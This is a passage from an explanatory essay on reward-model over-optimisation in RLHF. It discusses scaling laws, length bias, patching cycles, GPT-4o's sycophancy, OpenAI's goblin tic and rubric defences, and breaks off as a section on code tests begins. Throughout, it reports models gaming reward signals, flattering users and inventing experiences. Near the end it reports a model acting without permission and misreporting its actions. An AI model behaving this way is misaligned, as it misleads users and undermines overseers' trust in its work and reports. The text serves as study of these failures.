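The formula also implies how often raters agree. Two people who judge the replies above independently would make the same choice 57% of the time. If the scores differed by 3, they would agree 91% of the time. Agreement therefore depends on how close the two answers' scores are, as well as on the raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) simulated raters of this kind on 300,000 pairs of answers, with both answers in each pair drawn from the same model. The simulated rater chose the answer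 with the lower true score in 33.6% of cases. Two such raters would agree on between 55% and 66% of the pairs. Real raters can also disagree in ways the formula leaves out. For example, half of the retailer's customers might always want a warm apology and the other half always a tracking number, and a single score per reply cannot represent both groups.

Random disagreement tends to average out over many comparisons, but gaps in the data do not. Suppose the raters saw only replies of up to 300 words and usually preferred the longer ones. "Longer is better up to 300 words" and "longer is always better" then fit the data equally well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe this as a general problem in which many reward functions explain the same preferences, however large the sample. In this example, the choice between the two rules matters little while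 the policy writes 200-word replies, but a great deal once training has pushed them to 800 words because longer replies earn more reward.

Training tends to move the policy towards outputs on which the reward model is least reliable. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* gives the example of policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An over-optimised policy may also score highly on new prompts, but the scores no longer reflect what users want.

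### Selecting for quality and selecting for error

A simple calculation shows how much quality the retailer loses by choosing replies with an imperfect score. Suppose each reply's true quality is drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The retailer samples 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

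The sum of two such variables has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reply scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the winner's score, about 1.77, is true quality. If the scores had been exact, the retailer would have found a reply with a quality of about 2.51.

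*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normally distributed errors. The share of the score that reflects quality equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of quality, their variance would be four times as large, and only a fifth of the winner's score would reflect quality.

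In this model, more search still helps. The best of 10,000 replies scores about 5.45 and has a quality of about 2.72. A score of 5.4 could come from 2.7 of quality and 2.7 of error, or from average quality and an error of 5.4, but the first combination is about 1,500 times as likely because extreme values are so rare in a normal distribution. A very high score therefore nearly always requires some real quality.

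That changes if huge errors are only moderately rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 triggers a fault in the reward model that adds between 10 and 1,000 points, regardless of quality. This table gives the average true quality of the highest-scoring reply:

| Replies sampled | Exact score | Score with normal error | Normal error and the rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
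| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | about 0 |

The fault hardly ever appears in a sample of 10 replies, so someone who tested the reward model only on small samples would conclude that it worked. In a sample of 10,000, the fault almost certainly appears, and the reply with the biggest fault wins even though its quality is no better than average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze this fault mathematically in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as is often true of financial returns. They prove that if the score's errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, demanding ever higher scores brings expected quality back to the starting model's average. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit,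 demanding ever higher scores raises expected quality without limit.

They then examined two open reward models to see which case applied. They looked at the scores of tens of thousands of sampled texts and searched for token strings with unusually high scores. Most results looked light-tailed, although the scores one model gave random tokens were ambiguous. The search could not cover every possible text, so it does not rule out rare faults. Still, the results give little support to the idea that reward models usually fail because of a few extremely high scores.

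A more likely cause is that errors depend on what the reply contains. Kwa and colleagues show that even errors that average zero at every level of quality can cause problems. A reward model might score excellent and terrible replies exactly but make large errors, in both directions, on middling ones. A reply with a score of 6 is then almost certainly a middling one that the model overrated, since only about one reply in a billion would deserve that score. Selecting for high scores therefore favors the kind of reply that the model judges least accurately.

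Training makes this kind of error more harmful than a one-off search does. If the reward model overrates one particular sentence, the policy learns little that it can use on the next prompt. But if it overrates every apology by 0.1, the policy can learn to add apologies to every reply instead of producing them by chance. Length, a confident tone and flattery are features of this kind. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely flattering.

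### Measuring the rise and fall

By 2022 researchers had often seen true quality fall during RLHF, but they had seldom measured it carefully because reliable measurements need a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and used the gold model to score the policy's answers.

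They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest, as in the calculation above. To plot both against the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence from the starting policy, also called KL distance:

KL = average of log(new probability ÷ old probability), over answers from the new policy

If every answer the new policy gives is 100 times as probable as before, the KL distance is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. For best-of-n, the distance is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, which is 3.6 for the best of 100 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

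The gold score first rose with distance and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL distance, two curves fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The number α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 3, the best of about 22,000, the gain drops to 0.75, so the retailer would have generated nearly 150 times as many replies and received a worse one.

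Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, and its prediction held when they tested it at 60,000. They found that larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked higher and fell more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the policy larger did not make over-optimisation noticeably worse, although they tested only two sizes.

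*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes α partly to ordinary noise of the kind in the first calculation, which reduces the gain but cannot reverse it. It attributes the fall mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. This explanation fits the light tails later found in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, because light-tailed errors would not have caused a fall if they were independent of quality. But it remains an interpretation because the experiment did not separate the two causes.

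The experiment also leaves out a problem that reward models face in practice. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, whereas human raters can choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Predicting the raters' choices more accurately would not have prevented this.

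Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem.

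Aouad and colleagues filled a gap that the 2022 experiments had left, which was how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each one they searched among up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score reached. Their theory and their measurements both point to this rule:

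gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that the developer allows. Because of the logarithm, quality improves slowly with more data. If the gain followed √(log M) exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The rule also suggests that the allowed distance should grow with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more. Beyond that distance, the data no longer show which changes to the policy would improve quality.

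The square-root-logarithmic curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. With noisy labels it fit slightly less well, and for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fit equally well. These experiments again used a model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy. They are good evidence about the value of comparisons in that setting, but weaker evidence about the exact numbers in a commercial training run.

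The rule helps explain the difference from the date function, where the tests give new information about each attempt. A reward model can also score any number of new replies, but all the information in its scores comes from a fixed set of human choices. More computing power uses up that information without adding to it.

Developers can add to the reward model's training data by collecting new judgements on the policy's current outputs. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit for reinforcement learing if the policy covered the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and α and β stayed constant. The gain would increase by β × d × log k, so going from one stage to two would help as much as going from two to four. They did not test this, and they expected the formula to fail for very large k. Collecting new judgements also wouldn't correct errors that the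 new raters repeat.

### Penalising distance from the starting model

If reward models fail on unfamiliar outputs, an obvious defence is to keep the policy near familiar ones. RLHF tries to do this by including a drift penalty in the objective, reward − β × drift. (Here β is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in the curves above.) The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward ÷ β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

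If two replies were equally probable at the start and one scores 0.5 higher, the ideal policy gives the higher-scoring reply 148 times as often as the other when β = 0.1, but only 2.7 times as often when β = 0.5. The penalty doesn't depend on why a reply scored higher, so it weakens the effect of real kindness just as much as that of an unnecessary apology.

In the model that Aouad and colleagues use, a policy within a KL distance of K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations of quality, even with a perfect reward. A gain of 2 standard deviations requires a distance of at least 2, and a gain of 4 requires at least 8. A developer who doubts the score and limits the distance for safety therefore has to give up some improvement.

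Researchers disagree about whether the penalty does more than slow the policy's movement. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. Adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance but may take more training steps to reach that distance.

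The penalty can also fail altogether. Suppose the reward model gives a million points to one in a million of the starting model's answers. A policy that gives such an answer once in a thousand times gains about 1,000 points on average, yet its KL distance is only about 0.006, because 99.9% of its behaviour has not changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies always exist when rewards are heavy-tailed. They found no such policy for the reward models they tested. Using the best string from their search 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by just 0.026, with a KL distance of 13.35. They conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

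Stopping early, with or without a penalty, requires some way to tell when quality has peaked. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and used the other only as a test. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This method can detect quirks specific to one reward model. But if raters in both halves liked long replies, both models would learn to score them highly, and their scores would keep rising together.

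### One headline for every story

Kyle Corbitt, who founded the training company OpenPipe, has described an unusually clear case of a policy leaving its reward model's data behind. The fullest account is in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, a podcast interview from May 2026. Corbitt wanted to train a model to write good titles for Hacker News, a site where readers vote for links about technology and business. The experiment went as follows:

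1. Corbitt collected about 100,000 stories from the site, with their titles, full texts and numbers of upvotes.
2. A reward model learned to predict the number of upvotes from a title and a text. Its predictions were imperfect, since votes are partly luck, but they correlated strongly with the real numbers.
3. A language model received stories without their titles and wrote new ones, and reinforcement learning rewarded it with the predicted upvotes.

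For roughly the first 100 steps, the titles slowly improved. The model learned, for example, to capitalise only the first word, as readers of the site prefer. Then the average predicted score jumped from around 3 to around 180. Corbitt looked at the outputs and found that the model was ignoring the stories and giving every one the same title, which said that Google was laying off 75% of its workforce immediately.

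Corbitt told the story slightly differently in *How to Train Your Agent*, a 2025 conference talk, where the jump came near step 1,200 and the figure in the headline was 80%. The two accounts agree on everything that matters here, but they are recollections rather than a published experiment.

GRPO helps explain the suddenness. It gives a large advantage to a lone title that scores far above the rest of its group. Because the headline works equally well for every story, each prompt on which it appears makes the policy more likely to use it on all the others. A title that fits one story well has much less effect on what the policy writes for the next.

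Training had probably never required the reward model to check whether a title was true. Every title in its data came from the story beneath it, so there were no examples of dramatic headlines attached to unrelated texts. Learning that mass layoffs at Google attract votes was enough to predict well. Corbitt also said in the talk that the headline probably would have attracted votes. If so, the goal was partly at fault. Upvotes were only a proxy for a good title, so even a perfect forecast of them would have rewarded a false one.

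Corbitt fixed this by adding an LLM judge, a second language model that compared the title with the story and set the reward to zero if the story did not support everything in the title. Training then went smoothly. The judge added a condition that is much easier to check than taste and that ruled out the headline whatever its predicted score. It did not improve the forecast of readers' taste.

Corbitt is optimistic about such failures. A policy that finds a trick will use it as often as possible, so anyone who reads a sample of outputs every 50 or 100 steps is likely to notice. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Corbitt's team usually adjusts the judge and restarts a short run three to eight times before letting the training continue. Each run costs them only a few dozen to a few hundred dollars. Corbitt concedes that a lab that discovers the same kind of mistake after spending hundreds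 of millions of dollars may have to wait until its next model to fix it.

Corbitt also sells this kind of training at CoreWeave, the cloud company that bought OpenPipe, and tells listeners to take the advice with that in mind. Neither account includes the number of upvotes real readers gave the repaired titles. The argument about visibility is convincing for a trick as crude as using one headline for every story, but less so for a reply that is 20% longer than it should be, a fault no reader would notice in a sample of ten.

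### Length

Length is the most thoroughly studied of these less visible faults. Lamparth and colleagues call it a recurring example in both reward models and the policies trained on them. In separate experiments, Gao and colleagues noticed that optimised policies wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

To measure length bias, researchers have to separate length from quality. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did so with school mathematics problems, whose answers are right or wrong regardless of length. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They then measured how often each of five reward models scored the correct answer above the wrong one. A model without length bias would do equally well with the concise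 and padded versions.

None of the five models did. An older model based on DeBERTa could not tell concise correct answers from wrong ones any better than chance, yet it usually preferred correct answers that were padded, so it was rewarding the padding. The developers of several newer models had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, but this introduced the opposite bias. These models were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was wordy.

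Some preference for longer replies may be justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour more detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and sometimes ask for them. A customer with a missing parcel may well prefer four sentences about what happens next to a single line of sympathy. The reward model goes wrong by rewarding the length itself instead of the information that made the longer replies better. Longer replies ordinarily contain more information, but training weakens that link because padding is easier to produce than information.

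Developers can subtract points for each word, but the results have been mixed. In the 2024 experiments on direct training, a correction for length changed the balance between distance and quality but did not eliminate over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty in RLHF with GRPO by training a small Llama model against one of the reward models from the mathematics test. They compared no penalty with deductions of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, and repeated each run four times.

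The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. The mathematics study offers a likely reason for the added confidence. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it included an admission of doubt, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer included such an admission.

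## Why do repairs to tone and style keep needing further repairs?

If the length penalty made a model more confident, a developer might add a penalty for unjustified certainty, and would then have to find out what that penalty had changed. This is called whack-a-mole fixing, in which developers remove one unwanted behaviour and another appears.

### Four faults in one reward model

Suppose, for example, that the retailer's reward model rightly gives 4 points to a reply that tells the customer where the missing parcel is. It also gives undeserved points for four habits: 5 for an opening compliment, 3 for a second apology, 2 for exclamation marks and 1 for a closing line that praises the reply itself. At the start, each habit appears in half of the policy's attempts, independently of the others. Only one attempt in ten finds the parcel, because that requires looking it up in the courier's system.

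Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is about 3.35 points at the start, a reply with a compliment gets an advantage 5 ÷ 3.35 = 1.49 higher, on average, than a reply without one. Every habit becomes more common, but the compliment spreads fastest and someone soon notices it. The engineers change the reward model so that compliments earn nothing, and train again from the beginning. The table shows how much each feature adds to a reply's advantage at the start of each run:

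| Faults patched so far | Compliment | Second apology | Exclamation marks | Self-praise | Finding the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Compliment | 0 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| Compliment, apology | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| All but self-praise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 3.08 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |

Each patch makes training reinforce the remaining point-earning habits more strongly. Exclamation marks are worth 2 points throughout, but their effect on training doubles after two patches because the larger faults no longer outweigh them. Longer training without patches would eventually reinforce them too. Once every reply opens with a compliment, the compliment no longer gives any reply an advantage, and the second apology becomes the habit that gives the largest one. The patch keeps compliments out of the finished model but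 does not change which habit is reinforced next.

The last column is more encouraging, because each patch also strengthens the push towards finding the parcel. If the reward model has only these four faults and each patch fixes one without creating another, the engineers finish after four rounds. This is more likely on a narrow task, because the outputs vary in fewer ways and a person can read a fair sample of them.

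Faults can keep turning up partly because a chatbot that answers every kind of request gives a reward model many more features to misjudge. A joke that suits one request may be wrong for the next. A more capable model can also exploit faults that a weaker one never found. For example, it might invent a convincing location for the parcel and collect the 4 points without looking anything up. GRPO cannot reinforce that trick until it appears in some attempt, so tests on a weaker model may not reveal it.

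Patches can also create faults. If the engineers deduct points for apologies, a reply that blames the courier may become the best-scoring one. Suppose there are n faults at the start and each patch creates s new ones on average. As long as s is below 1, the expected number of patches is

n ÷ (1 − s)

Engineers fixing four faults need four patches if no patch creates a new fault. They need eight on average if half the patches create one, and forty if nine in ten do. If each patch creates an average of one or more new faults (s ≥ 1), the expected number of patches has no limit. Nobody can measure s in advance, but the formula shows how the same repair method could finish quickly in one project and take years in another.

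### What a perfect score would require

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that even a careful developer would find it very hard to write a score that never needs a patch. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the average proxy reward and lower the average true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

One of the paper's examples is a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because a set of rooms that scores higher than another is never worth less. So a proxy can leave things out and still be safe, at least for a robot that picks a fixed set of rooms.

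That changes when policies act at random. The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends on the current state and action. It applies to sets of policies that contain an open set, roughly a region where the probability of every action can move slightly in any direction. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The set of all random policies contains such a region, and so does the set of policies whose reward is already close to the best possible, so considering only good policies does not help.

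A proxy that ranks replies in the right order can still reward a policy for getting worse if the policy varies its replies at random. Suppose a curt reply is truly worth 0, a gushing one 0.6 and a kind one 1, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy that always writes one kind of reply cannot raise its score by switching to a worse kind. But a policy that is kind 80% of the time and curt 20% of the time has a true value and a score of 0.8. If training makes it always gush, its score rises to 0.9 while its true value falls to 0.6. The proxy would have to score gushing at exactly 0.6 to rule out every such change.

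The theorem doesn't show how large the loss will be. With gushing scored at 0.9, a change that raises the proxy score can reduce true value by up to 0.3. A patch that lowers the score for gushing to 0.7 cuts the possible loss to 0.1, and lowering it to 0.61 cuts the possible loss to 0.01. The proxy is still hackable after each patch, but the patches have removed nearly all of the possible loss.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the harmful change. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they consider their definition arguably too strict because it counts policies that training would hardly ever reach. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

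The conditions also don't cover every case. If a set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, although a developer may not know which one it is. A particular neural network can represent only some of the possible policies, and these may not include an open set. Skalse and colleagues give one example of an infinite set without an open subset that allows such a proxy, and one that does not.

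The theorem applies to test suites as well as reward models, so it cannot explain why tone causes more trouble than code. It does imply that patches will almost never make a score perfectly safe. Whether they make it safe enough depends on how large the remaining errors are and what training finds, which we can learn only from experience with real systems.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

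OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs data had probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

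Some invented numbers show how changes that seem harmless one at a time can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal takes 2 points off a flattering reply and user feedback adds 3. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery scores −1.0 overall, so training discourages it. Moving ten percentage points of weight to user feedback raises the score to −0.5. Training still discourages flattery, so testing that change alone would reveal no problem. After three such changes, the weights are 50% each, flattery scores +0.5, and training begins to encourage it.

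OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the model. But these tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also the new reward signal, so to that extent they were unlikely to reveal a bias in it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company released the model based on the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

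Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the worst of the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns even when the metrics are good.

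OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is probably closer to what the company wants, but it takes much longer to measure and is still a proxy. The rollback removed the new signal without correcting it, so the episode is weak evidence that repairs cause further faults. It is better evidence that a sensible addition to a reward can bring out a fault that another part of the reward had been suppressing.

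### The goblins

OpenAI's next well-documented case involved a fault that anyone could count: its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit through several versions. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked into its verbal tics and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

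Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time where they occurred gave a clue to the cause. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

Training explained more of it. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs from the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but playful answers were more likely to mention them, and the reward came to favor those mentions too.

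OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblins became more common without them too, by nearly the same proportion. Both kinds of response come from the same weights, so an update meant for one can change the other. Data reuse can then carry the habit into later models:

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. Goblins become more common in the policy's rollouts.
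3. Developers choose some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers.
4. A model trained on the examples mentions goblins more readily, and its outputs may supply the next set.

OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Removing the original reward alone would not have ended the habit, because the data already contained examples of it.

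In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured these mentions and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the agent's prompt to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in Willison, 2026).

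These repairs did not remove the habit from GPT-5.5's generation. In TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026), published about a week after OpenAI's explanation, a user preparing a presentation lists eight goblin phrases from one long conversation, including "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." The user then added a personal instruction against goblins. The conversation was in ChatGPT, so it does not show that the Codex instruction failed.

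A small experiment on LessWrong, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, asked several models ten times each for a creature beginning with G. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, with or without the Codex prompt, while GPT-5.2 without the prompt answered "goblin" half the time. A one-word answer can't contain a metaphor, so this kind of test could easily miss the habit the TidBITS user ran into.

The evidence on later models is indirect. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions", so repeated phrases have not gone away. OpenAI again offers users a list of wording to forbid, with a suggested prompt that bans "delve", "foster", "genuinely", conclusions that begin with "Bottom Line:" and sentences of the form "This isn't about X. It's about Y." The list includes no creatures, which suggests that goblins are no longer a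 leading complaint, though the guide doesn't measure how often the model mentions them.

### Ant Group's defence rubric

Commercial developers seldom publish their failed training runs, but researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group did. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on open-ended tasks such as creative writing and emotional support. They replaced the single reward-model score with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge uses to score each output. They built more than 10,000 rubrics and trained on about 5,000 examples.

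In the early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers sorted the attempts with abnormally high rewards by pattern and wrote a defence rubric against those patterns. The rubric gives a score of zero to any answer that contains praise for the user's question at the start or for the response itself. With this rubric in all the later stages, the sudden jumps in reward that had spoiled earlier runs became less of a problem, and training could continue for longer.

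Such a patch can be very specific. Under the published instructions for the defence rubric, a compliment counts as opening praise only if it is in the first sentence and is about the question. "This is a great question" therefore earns a zero, but praise for the user, or a compliment in the second sentence, does not count. Huang and colleagues describe one round of this defence, so we can't tell from their account whether the model moved on to those variants.

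The paper documents trade-offs between goals. When the researchers trained only on creativity and empathy, scores fell by about 6 points on two benchmarks that test following exact instructions. When they trained only on instructions, the score on a test of emotional intelligence fell by 2.2 points. They call this the "seesaw effect". Training on everything at once often reduced overall performance, so they taught instruction-following first and creative tasks afterwards. They describe this schedule as a pragmatic measure and don't claim that it solves the problem.

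The final model gained 5.2 points on average over seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following. It lost 1.9 points on one of the instruction tests and 4.3 on a programming benchmark, but gained 4.2 on the 2024 AIME. Some of these differences may be noise. Still, a developer who looked only at the average would miss the drop in programming.

One sample answer may show a side effect that the benchmarks were not designed to catch. Huang and colleagues wanted to remove the "AI-like" tone, and they used a rubric for a plain style with short sentences and restrained emotion. The original model, asked when it had felt most alive, replied that it does not have personal experiences. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps and wrote, "My body was a symphony of ache." This answer sounds less like a typical chatbot, but it is not plain and the trek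 never happened. It is a single example, and the researchers present it as a success.

Later research has tried to automate this kind of repair. As exploits appear during training, *CARE* (2026) rewrites criteria that contain a loophole and adds new ones for behaviour that no criterion covers. *AMARIS* (2026) has a language model revise the rubric and record what it learned; an example in its template is a rubric for wit that turned out to reward sarcasm. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training begins. It also describes a method by Yang and colleagues that leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the policy never trains against the same rubric twice. With automation, each round of repair takes less work, but automation does not by itself reduce the number of new faults that each repair creates.

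### Where the repairs settle

Corbitt's experience is the best evidence that the cycle of repairs can end. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Corbitt describes how the three to eight rounds usually go. The customer writes down what a good output looks like, and a judge model scores some samples. The customer reads a few high-scoring and low-scoring samples, and the team adjusts the judge's instructions until the scores look right. Then they train for thirty or forty steps and check the new outputs in the same way. A common problem is that the answers have become too long because the judge gives longer answers higher scores. After several rounds, Corbitt says, the model "runs out of things to reward hack on". The team then trains for hundreds or thousands of steps until the improvement levels off.

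As in the constructed example, the list of faults is short and patches rarely create new ones. Corbitt's customers mostly use small models for limited jobs such as phone support, where the model makes three or four calls to other software before it answers. A single person, the customer, also decides what counts as good. The repairs are much easier to finish because the training only has to satisfy that customer, though the people who receive the replies may not agree with the customer's judgment.

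Corbitt could not recall a reward hack that had been hard to find or fix. But Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that hacks in practice are often subtle and mixed up with several biases in the judge at once. So they planted known biases in a judge to see exactly when a policy began to exploit them. Both views may be right about different faults, since a team can't recall a mild hack it never noticed.

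OpenAI's account of the goblins offers another reason for optimism. The company says its investigation produced new tools for auditing a model's behaviour and fixing problems "at their root". A ban on words has to name every creature, and the list in Codex already included pigeons. Removing the reward that favoured the creatures deals with them all at once, including any that nobody has noticed yet. If many symptoms share one cause, fixing causes may take far fewer repairs than fixing symptoms.

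But the goblins were unusually easy to trace, because a program can count a rare word and compare outputs with and without it. Flattery and false warmth have no such marker. Even so, OpenAI took several months after the first count to find the cause, and by then another model was in training. OpenAI solved the problem by dropping both the reward and the personality the reward was meant to train. That stopped the reward from producing more goblins, but it did not show how to reward playfulness without also rewarding some other tic.

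Some faults in a general-purpose model may also be opposite extremes of the same behavior. In tests on coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it seldom did. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, asks more questions and may stop when the user expects it to continue, according to OpenAI's guide, which includes prompts instructing it to take reversible steps without asking.

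Then, in September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the new model was less lazy, but it pressed ahead without permission and was not always honest about what it had done. Pearl does not link the regressions to the work on laziness, and they may have had separate causes. However, a reward for finishing more of the task could plausibly encourage a model to skip questions that would delay it. The right number of questions also varies by user and task, so a correction that makes the model ask fewer may suit a programmer who wants to be left alone, but not someone whose files the model is about to delete.

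## Can a model pass the check without doing the task? The case of code

If a date function is checked with twenty tests, a version that only stores the twenty answers earns the same reward as one that works on every date. The main objection to calling code a verifiable task is that reinforcement learning may produce models that are better at passing tests than at programming. How much this matters depends on how often wrong programs pass and whether training makes such passes more common.

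### How many accepted programs are right?

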